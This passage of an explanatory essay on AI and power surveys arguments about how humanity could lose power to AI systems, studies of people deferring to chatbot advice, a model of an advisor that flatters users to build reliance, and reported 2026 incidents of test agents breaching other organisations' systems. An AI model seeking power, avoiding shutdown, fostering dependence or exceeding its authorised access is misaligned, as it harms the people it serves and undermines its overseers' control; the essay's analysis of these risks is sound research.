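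Lazar says that participation is not enough as long as the company makes the final decision. His example is smartphone contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Google and Apple designed a system that protected privacy but couldn't support the work of human contact tracers. He argues that public health authorities in democracies should have decided how to balance the two, whether or not the companies' balance was right. In his terms, it matters *how* power is used and *who* uses it, as well as *what* it achieves.

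The most useful safeguard depends on the case. A right of appeal would help the woman if somebody had entered her income wrongly. If she really earns €1,510, the rule would have to change, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. An appeal is nearly useless against a recommender, because people don't know what it never showed them. Outside auditors would have a better chance of finding a problem if they could compare what thousands of users see. They could also put the same questions to a chatbot many times, which a single user is unlikely to do.

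Mühlhoff wants strong regulation of the whole industry. AI researchers often ask how to align a system with human values, meaning how to make it pursue what people want. Mühlhoff thinks the pressing problem is aligning the companies, and that this requires laws backed by a political movement. Such regulation would cover the recommender's business model, which an audit of individual recommendations might leave untouched. His proposal is less specific about what a manager should do when an agent starts cancelling contracts.

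Accountability is harder to define if the machine itself holds some of the power. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that people are truly free only if they can hold algorithms and their developers to account. An algorithm can't pay compensation or lose a contract as a developer can, so holding it to account has to mean that somebody can correct it, restrict it or take it out of use.

For the office agent, this would mean limits on its autonomy, such as a spending cap, required approval before it ends a contract, and access that expires after five days. But if the manager had to approve each of the 200 daily actions and each approval took two minutes, she would need 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, and she might as well do much of the work herself. The firm therefore has a reason to loosen the limits, especially after a few weeks without a mistake. Requiring approval only for payments and for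 actions that are hard to undo would save most of that time.

Lazar goes further where the stakes are high, arguing that societies shouldn't hand governing power to AI systems even if researchers could make them serve human interests reliably. Like a benevolent dictator, a system might produce good results and still lack the authority to rule. But if citizens could vote the system out, they would have effective control over it, so by his own test it would not hold power independently. His objection is therefore strongest against a system that people can't remove.

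## How could humanity as a whole lose power to AI systems?

AI systems might seize power from humanity against people's wishes, or people might hand it over bit by bit without ever deciding to give up control. Either would involve much more power than an office agent has over a small printing company when it cancels the company's contract.

### Three forms of disempowerment

*Domination*, one of three harms that Bales distinguishes, is illegitimate power over people. Suppose AI systems run the electricity grid and could cut off any town that refuses to send workers to build data centres. On Pettit's account, the systems would dominate the towns even if they never did so. Bales thinks AI systems are likely to have this unused power if they become capable and numerous enough and gain control of armies and economies, so he concentrates on whether they would use it.

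*Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a good life, which includes finding food and shelter, making friends and doing something meaningful. For example, AI systems might take so much farmland and energy for their own projects that families can't afford to eat or heat their homes. These families would have much less power to live as they want, even though nobody is giving them orders.

*Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and running a flourishing society on Earth, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would live well day to day but have no say in most of what happened. Some philosophers might deny that these people are disempowered, and Bales leaves that question partly open.

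Disenfranchisement here concerns humanity as a whole. If one human dictator decided everything, nearly every human would be powerless, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense. Disenfranchisement also differs from extinction, but would make it more likely, because people who want humanity to survive currently make many important decisions.

### Why the simple argument fails

The shortest argument that AI will disempower people goes like this:

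1. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others, probably including humans, will lose it.

Bales objects that "power" changes meaning between the first two steps. Step 1 is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but false of power to do things. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and her patients gain years of life to pursue their own plans.

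Step 2, however, is about power to do things. The usual argument for this step relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to seek the same means. For example, an AI system that manages a chain of pharmacies and one that searches for large prime numbers could both do more with extra money and computers, and neither could do anything after being switched off. If such systems choose actions because those actions promote a goal, they may try to acquire money and computers, and to avoid being switched off, without being asked.

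People who worry about takeover add that future systems may be more capable and more numerous than humans, and may already run much of the economy and the armed forces. They also argue that developers don't yet know how to ensure that a system's goals include respect for people. Even if all this is right, it shows only that AI systems could get better at achieving things.

The argument that capable AI systems will seek power may not be right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that resources can be useful to a system without every capable system having to seek power or resist people who intervene. Whether a system does so depends on how it works and what limits people place on it.

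### How the argument can be repaired

Bales examines how AI systems might acquire and use power, to explain how more capable systems could leave people able to do less.

One way AI systems could gain power at humanity's expense is by acquiring *resources* that people need. Some resources are limited, and some are easier to steal than to produce, though a better mining technique can leave everyone with more metal. If a region has enough electricity for its homes and factories, and AI systems then outbid them for half of it, the residents are worse off even if nobody threatens them. The systems could also damage people's surroundings while using what they have acquired, as a factory does when it pollutes a river.

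Another is *human labour*. If a system needs roads, chips or repairs that people are good at providing, it can achieve more by controlling what people do. The last is *the removal of threats*, since people who act freely might shut the system down or build a competitor. In both cases, the system seeks power over people because this helps with some other goal, even if it doesn't value power itself.

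A weakness of these arguments is that power over people is useful only to systems of middling capability. A weak system couldn't get such power, and a very strong one might leave people alone because it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. If AI improves fairly smoothly, some systems will pass through this zone. But the zone might not exist, because any system able to overpower people may already be too capable to need them.

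The argument about resources doesn't depend on this zone, because a system could take land and energy that people need even if those people were neither useful to it nor a threat.

AI systems might also do better by trading with people than by forcing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system could gain 60 units by paying people to work, or 100 by forcing them. If it uses force, there is a 20% chance that people shut it down, which would cost it 500 units. The expected gain from force is

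0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20

so the system does better to pay. If the chance of a shutdown were only 2%, force would be worth 88 and the system would do better to use it. The two options are equal when the chance is just under 7%. The argument from trade is therefore only as good as people's ability to fight back.

Bales gives some reasons to think people could keep power. They would have AI systems of their own, and if several powerful systems compete, people might ally with some against others. But he also cites research on wars between humans that found trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. So a world with many AI systems might give people more allies but also make each system depend less on trade with them. Even peaceful trade can create dependence.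 Critics say, for example, that rich countries use loans and trade institutions to control poorer ones.

The risk also depends heavily on the scope of a system's goals. A program that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for vast resources. One that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more, and might treat even slight human interference as an obstacle. Bales thinks that large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more plausible if some systems have such open-ended goals, and that nobody yet knows whether they will. Even if every system has modest goals, a very large number of them, each taking a little, could still leave people short of resources.

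Bales ends with ten claims about AI systems' goals, their ability to gain power and the world around them. People could lose a great deal even if not all of them are true. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts the assumptions of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI takeover, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

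### Losing power without a seizure

People could also lose power even if no AI system tried to take it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that make a system more of an agent: people give it a goal without specifying how to reach it, it affects the world without a human stepping in, it acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that build on one another over a long period.

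Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. With a more agentic system, she enters only the subject and the system picks the papers, which saves her work but also takes that choice away from her.

One scholar who delegates decisions to AI systems loses little power, but if ministers, managers and judges all do the same, there may be important choices that no person makes. Chan and colleagues treat this loss of collective decision-making power as a harm distinct from the concentration of power in a few hands. Some people gain power when it is concentrated, but even the owners of the systems may lose influence over what happens when power diffuses away from humans altogether.

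Chan and colleagues insist that people remain responsible for the systems they build. But they think ruling out machine agency altogether is a mistake, because people who do so won't recognise when they are giving up their own agency.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to whole societies. People have some deliberate influence over the large systems they depend on, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without them. Even a king who doesn't care about his peasants needs enough of them alive to bring in the harvest. The paper argues that AI could weaken both kinds of influence as it replaces human work and thinking, even if AI improves only in small steps.

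### The economy

Employers need people as workers and pay them wages. People spend those wages on things they want, so companies have a reason to make food, houses and films that people like.

Suppose an AI system can do an accountant's job for a tenth of her salary. A company that keeps its accountants has higher costs than its rivals, so even a sympathetic boss may feel she has to replace them. If the same thing happens in most occupations, and no new jobs appear that people do better, wages make up a smaller share of all income. Companies then have less reason to serve people who live on wages, and more reason to serve whoever has the money.

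Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. The figures below are invented and leave out price changes.

| | Total income | Wages | Wages as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $60 | 60% |
| Relative loss | $200 | $70 | 35% |
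| Absolute loss | $200 | $20 | 10% |

In the middle row, workers can buy more than before, so they may not notice that the economy now responds less to what they want. In the bottom row, they are much poorer even though total income has doubled.

So far, the winners are the people who own the machines, so power has only shifted between people. For humanity as a whole to lose power, the owners would have to lose influence too. They might, if AI systems made better investments than they did and every owner who overruled the systems fell behind. The owners could eventually make few of the decisions while still legally owning everything. This step is less certain than the loss of wages, because a rich owner can afford to accept a lower return to get her way.

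### Culture

People have always written the stories, songs and arguments that make up a culture and decided which ones to pass on. This limits how harmful a culture can become. For example, a religious sect that forbids its members to have children or recruit anyone will eventually disappear.

The limit is weaker if AI systems produce much of the culture, choose who sees it and increasingly consume it themselves. An idea could then spread because it suits the systems that distribute it, regardless of its effect on people. For example, a company that sells AI companions could test thousands of ways to keep lonely customers talking. If persuading customers that their friends don't understand them works best, that belief will spread without anyone intending it.

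The part about culture is the hardest of the three to test. People spread many harmful ideas before AI, including the fashion for smoking, and culture has no measure like the wage share to show how much influence people still have. AI can also help people make things they would otherwise never have had the time or money to make.

### The state

A state needs taxes from people's work, officials to carry out its policies, and soldiers and police to obey orders. Even dictators depend on these people. If enough soldiers refuse to shoot at a crowd, the ruler may have to leave.

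If AI companies paid most taxes, software did most officials' work, and drones replaced most soldiers, the state would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Strikes would do less damage, and fewer soldiers could refuse orders. Elections might continue, but if laws became so complicated that only AI systems could follow them, representatives might approve proposals they didn't understand.

States that live on oil money offer a rough comparison. Many tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. A state can therefore keep serving its citizens when it depends less on their taxes, at least if its institutions were already strong. The comparison is limited because Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

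### Why one loss could lead to another

When people lose influence in one of these areas, they normally use another to win it back. Workers whose wages have fallen can vote for a party that promises to tax the AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this could fail because the three areas affect one another. Companies with more money can spend more on lobbying, and a government that relies on them for revenue has a reason to listen. If AI systems supply most of the news, voters may never hear a good case for the tax.

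The connections can also work in people's favour, because control of one system could help people keep control of the other two. If voters pass the tax while they still have influence, the revenue could support people without jobs and pay for independent newspapers.

This route needs fewer assumptions about AI systems' motives than a takeover does. The systems don't need unlimited goals or any wish to control people, and no one uses force. But it requires AI to do nearly all important work better or more cheaply than people, and the pressure to use AI to be stronger than people's resistance.

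### Could people take the power back?

Delegation can be reversible. A town that uses software to plan its bus routes can go back to human planners if the routes are bad. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way to regain it. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, so proof that people have delegated a great deal would not show that they can't undo it.

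The means could disappear through lack of practice. If the town has had no human planners for 40 years, nobody may remember how to do the job or be able to tell whether the software does it well. Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) builds a mathematical model of this process in government. In the model, institutions spend their money and their experts' time on whichever crisis is most visible. They hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation is slow, and those decisions become harder to take back as officials lose the skills to make them. Meanwhile, the AI systems continue to apply values that people chose years earlier and may since have rejected.

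In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls too low to recover in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal way to contest decisions. No measurements of real governments support these figures. The simulations show that safeguards can fail if they depend on the skills people are losing. Sahoo proposes protecting those skills, for example by guaranteeing the budgets of institutions that prevent long-term problems and reserving some major decisions for people even when people are slower.

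### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that societies would drift into this so passively. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. He accepts that both accounts improve on older takeover stories by including the economy, culture and politics, but he thinks they still treat technology as the driver of history, while people merely react. In particular, he says that the feedback loops they describe only ever make matters worse, and that they leave out conflict.

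Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe about a situation as well as to the facts. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money, and even a healthy bank may collapse. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs might strike, form a political party or push for a ban long before it happens. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

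A calculation shows why the missing feedback matters. Suppose people start out making all of a society's important decisions, and each year they hand AI 10% of those they still make. After 20 years, people make only about 12% of the decisions. If they also take back 5% of the AI's decisions each year, their share levels off at a third, and if they take back 10%, it levels off at a half.

But Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that people's ability to resist may shrink along with their power. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. If the 5% that people take back falls in proportion to the share of decisions they still make, that share falls towards zero instead of levelling off at a third. If people start with a stronger response, taking back 20% at full strength, their share settles at a half even though the response weakens in the same way. So Jedlička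 is right that resistance could change the outcome, but it would probably have to be strong and begin early.

The image of the door also fits some choices better than others. A country could collectively decide not to let AI run its courts. A company whose competitors have all replaced their accountants with AI has much less choice, as does a government that fears a rival's army. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, which could help people by preserving examples of another way to live, or could pressure more cautious countries to catch up.

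He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before it exists. If his criticism is right, humanity is less likely to slide smoothly into powerlessness, but people could still lose a violent conflict over AI.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan, who criticised the focus on bias in hiring and bail, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor hold that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable. Their central claim is that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects.

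Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from invention to adaptation into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies use it to build a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Some people start to use the product, and finally organisations and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

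Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because improving a system doesn't remove obstacles outside it. A drug that an AI system invented overnight would still need a two-year trial.

They also distinguish capability from power. In a passage from their original essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they reject the idea that very capable AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. This directly answers Kulveit and colleagues, since people who do necessary work still earn wages and can still strike.

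The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, producing models so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Better models might overcome some of the outside obstacles, for instance by predicting a drug's effects well enough for regulators to accept a shorter trial. But regulators would still have to agree, so the disagreement is partly about institutions and can't be settled by studying the models alone.

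*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive slowly at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they are recommending a way to deal with AI, not classifying technologies as normal or abnormal, and that a slow arrival gives people time to use that approach.

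Slow change is more reassuring about a sudden takeover than about gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. Outside obstacles stop an AI system from taking power that people refuse to give it, but Kulveit and colleagues describe people removing those obstacles themselves because delegating to AI is cheaper. Jobs that involve controlling AI are under the same pressure. One example is the manager who would need more than six hours a day to approve her office agent's actions. Her firm would save money by letting the agent do more without her.

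Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. They wrote this in September 2025, before agents broke out of their limits in 2026, so their view of the difficulty now looks too confident. Laws could still require human approval for important decisions, which would protect both the jobs and human control. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that people will lose control of AI soon, but they call it as much a prescription as a prediction, and they don't try to say what comes after the world they describe.

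## Are people giving up control to AI systems now?

People already follow advice from AI systems and hand them work, and developers have sometimes failed to keep AI agents within their limits. Deferring to a system, losing control of it and losing power can each happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job and follows its advice. She has deferred to it, but she could have ignored it, and if the advice was good, she may now have more power to live as she wants.

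### 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above nature when she doesn't really think that. Or she might ask it to write her public comment, which might not express her view.

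This differs from losing power. A prisoner counts as empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values. Even a rich man doesn't count as empowered if he believes in an imaginary plot. The definition leaves out most lost skills, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite map doesn't count as worse off. It also leaves out deference by itself, since people often have good reason to trust a doctor or a parent.

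Conversations rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of individual ones.

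| What the conversation might distort | A severe case | Share rated severe | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that risked seriously distorting someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

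The figures in the last column are probably too low. They include people who sent a message Claude had drafted and later told Claude they regretted it, but not people who regretted it and never told Claude.

Users usually invited Claude's influence by asking for what it gave them. In the most common pattern involving beliefs, a user wanted a suspicion confirmed, Claude confirmed it enthusiastically, and the user built on the answer. Other users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and accepted them almost unchanged.

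Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. A change in who gives feedback might explain it. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may complain about faulty code, which would leave emotional conversations as a larger part of the sample. New Claude models came out at about the time of the rise, but the increase was gradual and the researchers don't attribute it to them.

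Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their own values. Users can't complain about a false belief while they still hold it, though they can notice when they wish they hadn't sent a message. A developer that trained its models only to earn approval might therefore encourage disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts and a *preference model*, a program that scores answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

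The study covers one company's product, looks at each conversation alone, and relies on a Claude model to judge Claude. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Small errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The figures are better evidence of which subjects carry more risk than of how common severe cases are.

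### Experiments on following advice

Conversation records can't show what people would have done without an AI system. Experiments can, at least for small decisions.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The rate was above 60% even for high-stakes advice. It was 77.7% when the model had personal details about the user and 73.6% when it didn't.

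This is strong evidence of deference, although it relies on people's own accounts, and it isn't evidence of harm. The researchers found possibly harmful advice in only 0.09% of the model's messages, and they blocked those messages. Compared with a chat about hobbies, the advice had no lasting effect on well-being.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people follow AI advice even when it is wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one experiment, with 359 people, some worked alone and others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had set the chatbot to give the right answer about half the time and the obvious wrong one otherwise. People with access to the chatbot opened it for about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

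The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have fallen for the same wrong answer by themselves. The success rates are more informative. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The wrong advice raised the chance of a wrong answer from 54.2% to 68.5%, so Dahl's measure of power (M), the change in the probability of an act, is about 0.14.

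People with the chatbot still did slightly better overall, getting about 51% right, even though half its answers were wrong. But they were also more confident (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for correct answers and given feedback after each one. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people. That may be right, but managers usually know more about their own work than volunteers know about trick puzzles.

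AI advice may also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it.

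In another of the experiments, with 812 people, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When the researchers paid ten cents for a right answer and took away ten cents for a wrong one, people with AI consulted it a little less and got 17% right, but they still almost never declined to answer. In a further experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as summaries now do in many search engines. Among people not paid for accuracy, the share who declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

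The results from Marcoccia and colleagues show that people can be free to ignore an AI system and still hardly ever do so. They don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary life, because the researchers picked questions that the model would fail. Only ten cents and a fact about a film were at stake, and people might be more careful with a bigger decision, such as a mortgage.

### Does deference grow, and can AI change minds?

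It takes more than one session to measure whether people come to rely on a system more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, one had access to their earlier conversations, and one had their answers to a long questionnaire. People's willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose by a small amount per session, about 0.08 of a standard deviation, which adds up to about a third of a standard deviation from the first day to the last.

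By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. With two of the three versions, they also felt less comfortable asking people than they had before the study. The version with the questionnaire didn't have this effect on asking friends and experts. But all the participants used a chatbot, so there is no group without AI to compare them with. The increase in willingness to take advice also comes from an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more suggestions that were plainly impossible.

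An AI system built to persuade, unlike one that gives advice, is meant to change what someone thinks or does. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier study of political persuasion in which tailoring arguments to each person mattered less than the model's size, training and instructions on rhetoric. If so, an AI system may not need much information about people to persuade them.

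In a fundraising campaign, an AI system that can raise money from strangers gives power over them to the organisation that chose the cause and collects the donations. The experiments therefore show that AI can be an effective means of power, which the puzzles don't, but not that people are losing power to the AI itself. They also don't show how long the effects last, and Glickman and Sharot's finding that people can absorb a system's bias into their own judgements raises the same question.

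### A model of growing reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) is a mathematical paper about what could happen over a long relationship with a system that can only give advice. It contains no data about people.

In the model, a person and an AI advisor interact in rounds. The symbol ε stands for the person's reliance, the probability that she does what the advisor recommends in a given round. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. After each round her reliance changes:

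next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. The term (1 − ε) makes reliance grow more slowly as it nears 100%. Oberman gives the example of a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions. They are usually right, so he stops checking, and after a year he couldn't find the way alone.

In each round, the advisor either gives the most helpful answer or gives a slightly worse one that builds reliance, perhaps by flattering the user. It tries to maximize the user's total approval over the relationship. Another assumption is that people who rely on an advisor approve of the same answer more, because they question it less. By building reliance, the advisor therefore loses some approval now but gains more later.

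In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building message costs 0.1 units of approval. It raises reliance from zero to one percentage point, which earns 0.01 units in every later round. Approval counts for 5% less with each round of delay, and reliance doesn't fade. In a conversation of 15 rounds, the first such message earns back

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

which is less than it cost, so the advisor does best to be helpful throughout. With a sixteenth round, the message earns 0.102 and the investment pays. If the relationship never ended, the best strategy would be to send 64 of these messages, until the person followed the advice about 47% of the time, and then to be helpful for ever.

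The exact switch point, between 15 and 16 rounds, depends on the chosen numbers. If the advisor lost half as much by sending the message, it would already gain from building reliance in a conversation of seven rounds. The more general prediction is that the same advisor, with the same aim, could be harmless in short conversations but encourage dependence once it has a long memory, which a safety test lasting a few rounds would miss.

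Oberman also compares safeguards. Checking before release that the advisor has little influence doesn't help, because its influence grows afterwards. A fixed cap on reliance would limit how much more control the person can lose. Wiping the advisor's memory often enough would remove the reason to build reliance, provided each wipe also reset the person's reliance to zero. Neither safeguard would undo decisions she had already made on bad advice or restore skills she had lost. It is also unclear how a developer could enforce a limit on how often someone takes advice.

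The model assumes that reliance grows with use, so it doesn't explain why this happens. The rise that Akbulut and colleagues measured over five days is consistent with the assumption but provides little evidence about what happens over years. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third road. Finally, it assumes that training would produce an advisor that plans across a whole relationship, which no experiment described here has tested.

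### How much work people delegate

The clearest figures on delegation come from AI companies, which probably use agents more than almost anyone else. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a later post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models produced the ratings behind the estimate.

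OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

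Outside the AI industry, the consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. These figures are shares of companies, so a company that uses agents for a tenth of its customer emails might count the same as one that uses them throughout its business.

Delegation on this scale gives AI systems many more choices to make, but the percentages don't show who could overrule those choices. A programmer who reads every line that Claude writes keeps much more control than one who approves 500 lines at a glance, yet both would add the same amount to Anthropic's 80%.

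### When agents broke their limits

In 2026, AI agents acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission while their developers were testing or training them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

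Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Both companies stopped some of their work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests that involved outside systems and paused its riskier training for several weeks. But on 20 September, another OpenAI agent got outside the limits of a training run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved a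 new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

For several days in July, OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, so it did not have effective control of them. On Lazar's test, that supports the claim that the agents themselves briefly held some power over Hugging Face. This power was not lasting, because OpenAI could act against the agents once it had identified them, and both companies could suspend their own projects. Agents with lasting power would keep money, computers or access that people couldn't take back, or would carry on after their developers tried to stop them.

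Still, a lapse that people can correct may happen again, as it did in September. Somebody also has to notice the lapse, and here the first public warning came from the victim. It was also unusually easy for the developers to stop, because pausing a test or a training run mostly just loses the company time and money. A benefits office that pays people through a program would find it harder to switch that program off.

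### Measuring human power

None of the figures so far measures how much power people have. Researchers have proposed several ways to do it.

Oberman defines a person's power as the best result she can be sure of, whatever the advisor says. In his example, a person values one task and would always do it if left alone. If she follows advice 47% of the time, she can be sure of doing the task only 53% of the time. By that measure she has lost power even if the advisor always recommends the task, because it could stop recommending it. Oberman takes this idea from Pettit, who gives the example of a doorkeeper who has power over people even while leaving every door open. Oberman has calculated the measure only for invented cases. To use it on a real person, researchers would need to know what she wants, what she could achieve alone and how often she would follow bad advice.

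*Empowerment*, in the technical sense, measures how many different outcomes someone can reliably bring about. A person who can get to any of eight places has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8. If half the places close, she has 2 bits. The measure doesn't depend on which places she cares about, so losing her family's home and gaining two shopping centres would count as an improvement. Oberman notes, citing earlier research, that an AI system that tries to increase one person's empowerment can also reduce other people's.

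Another measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals. The result depends on which goals the researcher includes and how likely she thinks each is. Oberman avoids this by using only the goals the person actually has.

Researchers have applied some related measures to real AI systems. The benchmark HumanAgencyBench tests how often assistants behave in ways that support people's agency, and *Who's in Charge?* rates real conversations. Neither would show whether someone has become poorer, lost a skill she needs or can no longer do without the system, because the benchmark measures only the assistant's behaviour and the ratings deliberately leave out people's wider abilities and resources.

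An employer could get closer to Oberman's measure by withdrawing its AI agents for a week each year and recording which jobs its staff could still do, how long they took and which mistakes they caught. Worse results from one year to the next would show that the staff were losing the ability to work without the agents, but not whether the agents or the employer had gained power over them.

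## Do AI systems favour AI-written work, and who loses by it?

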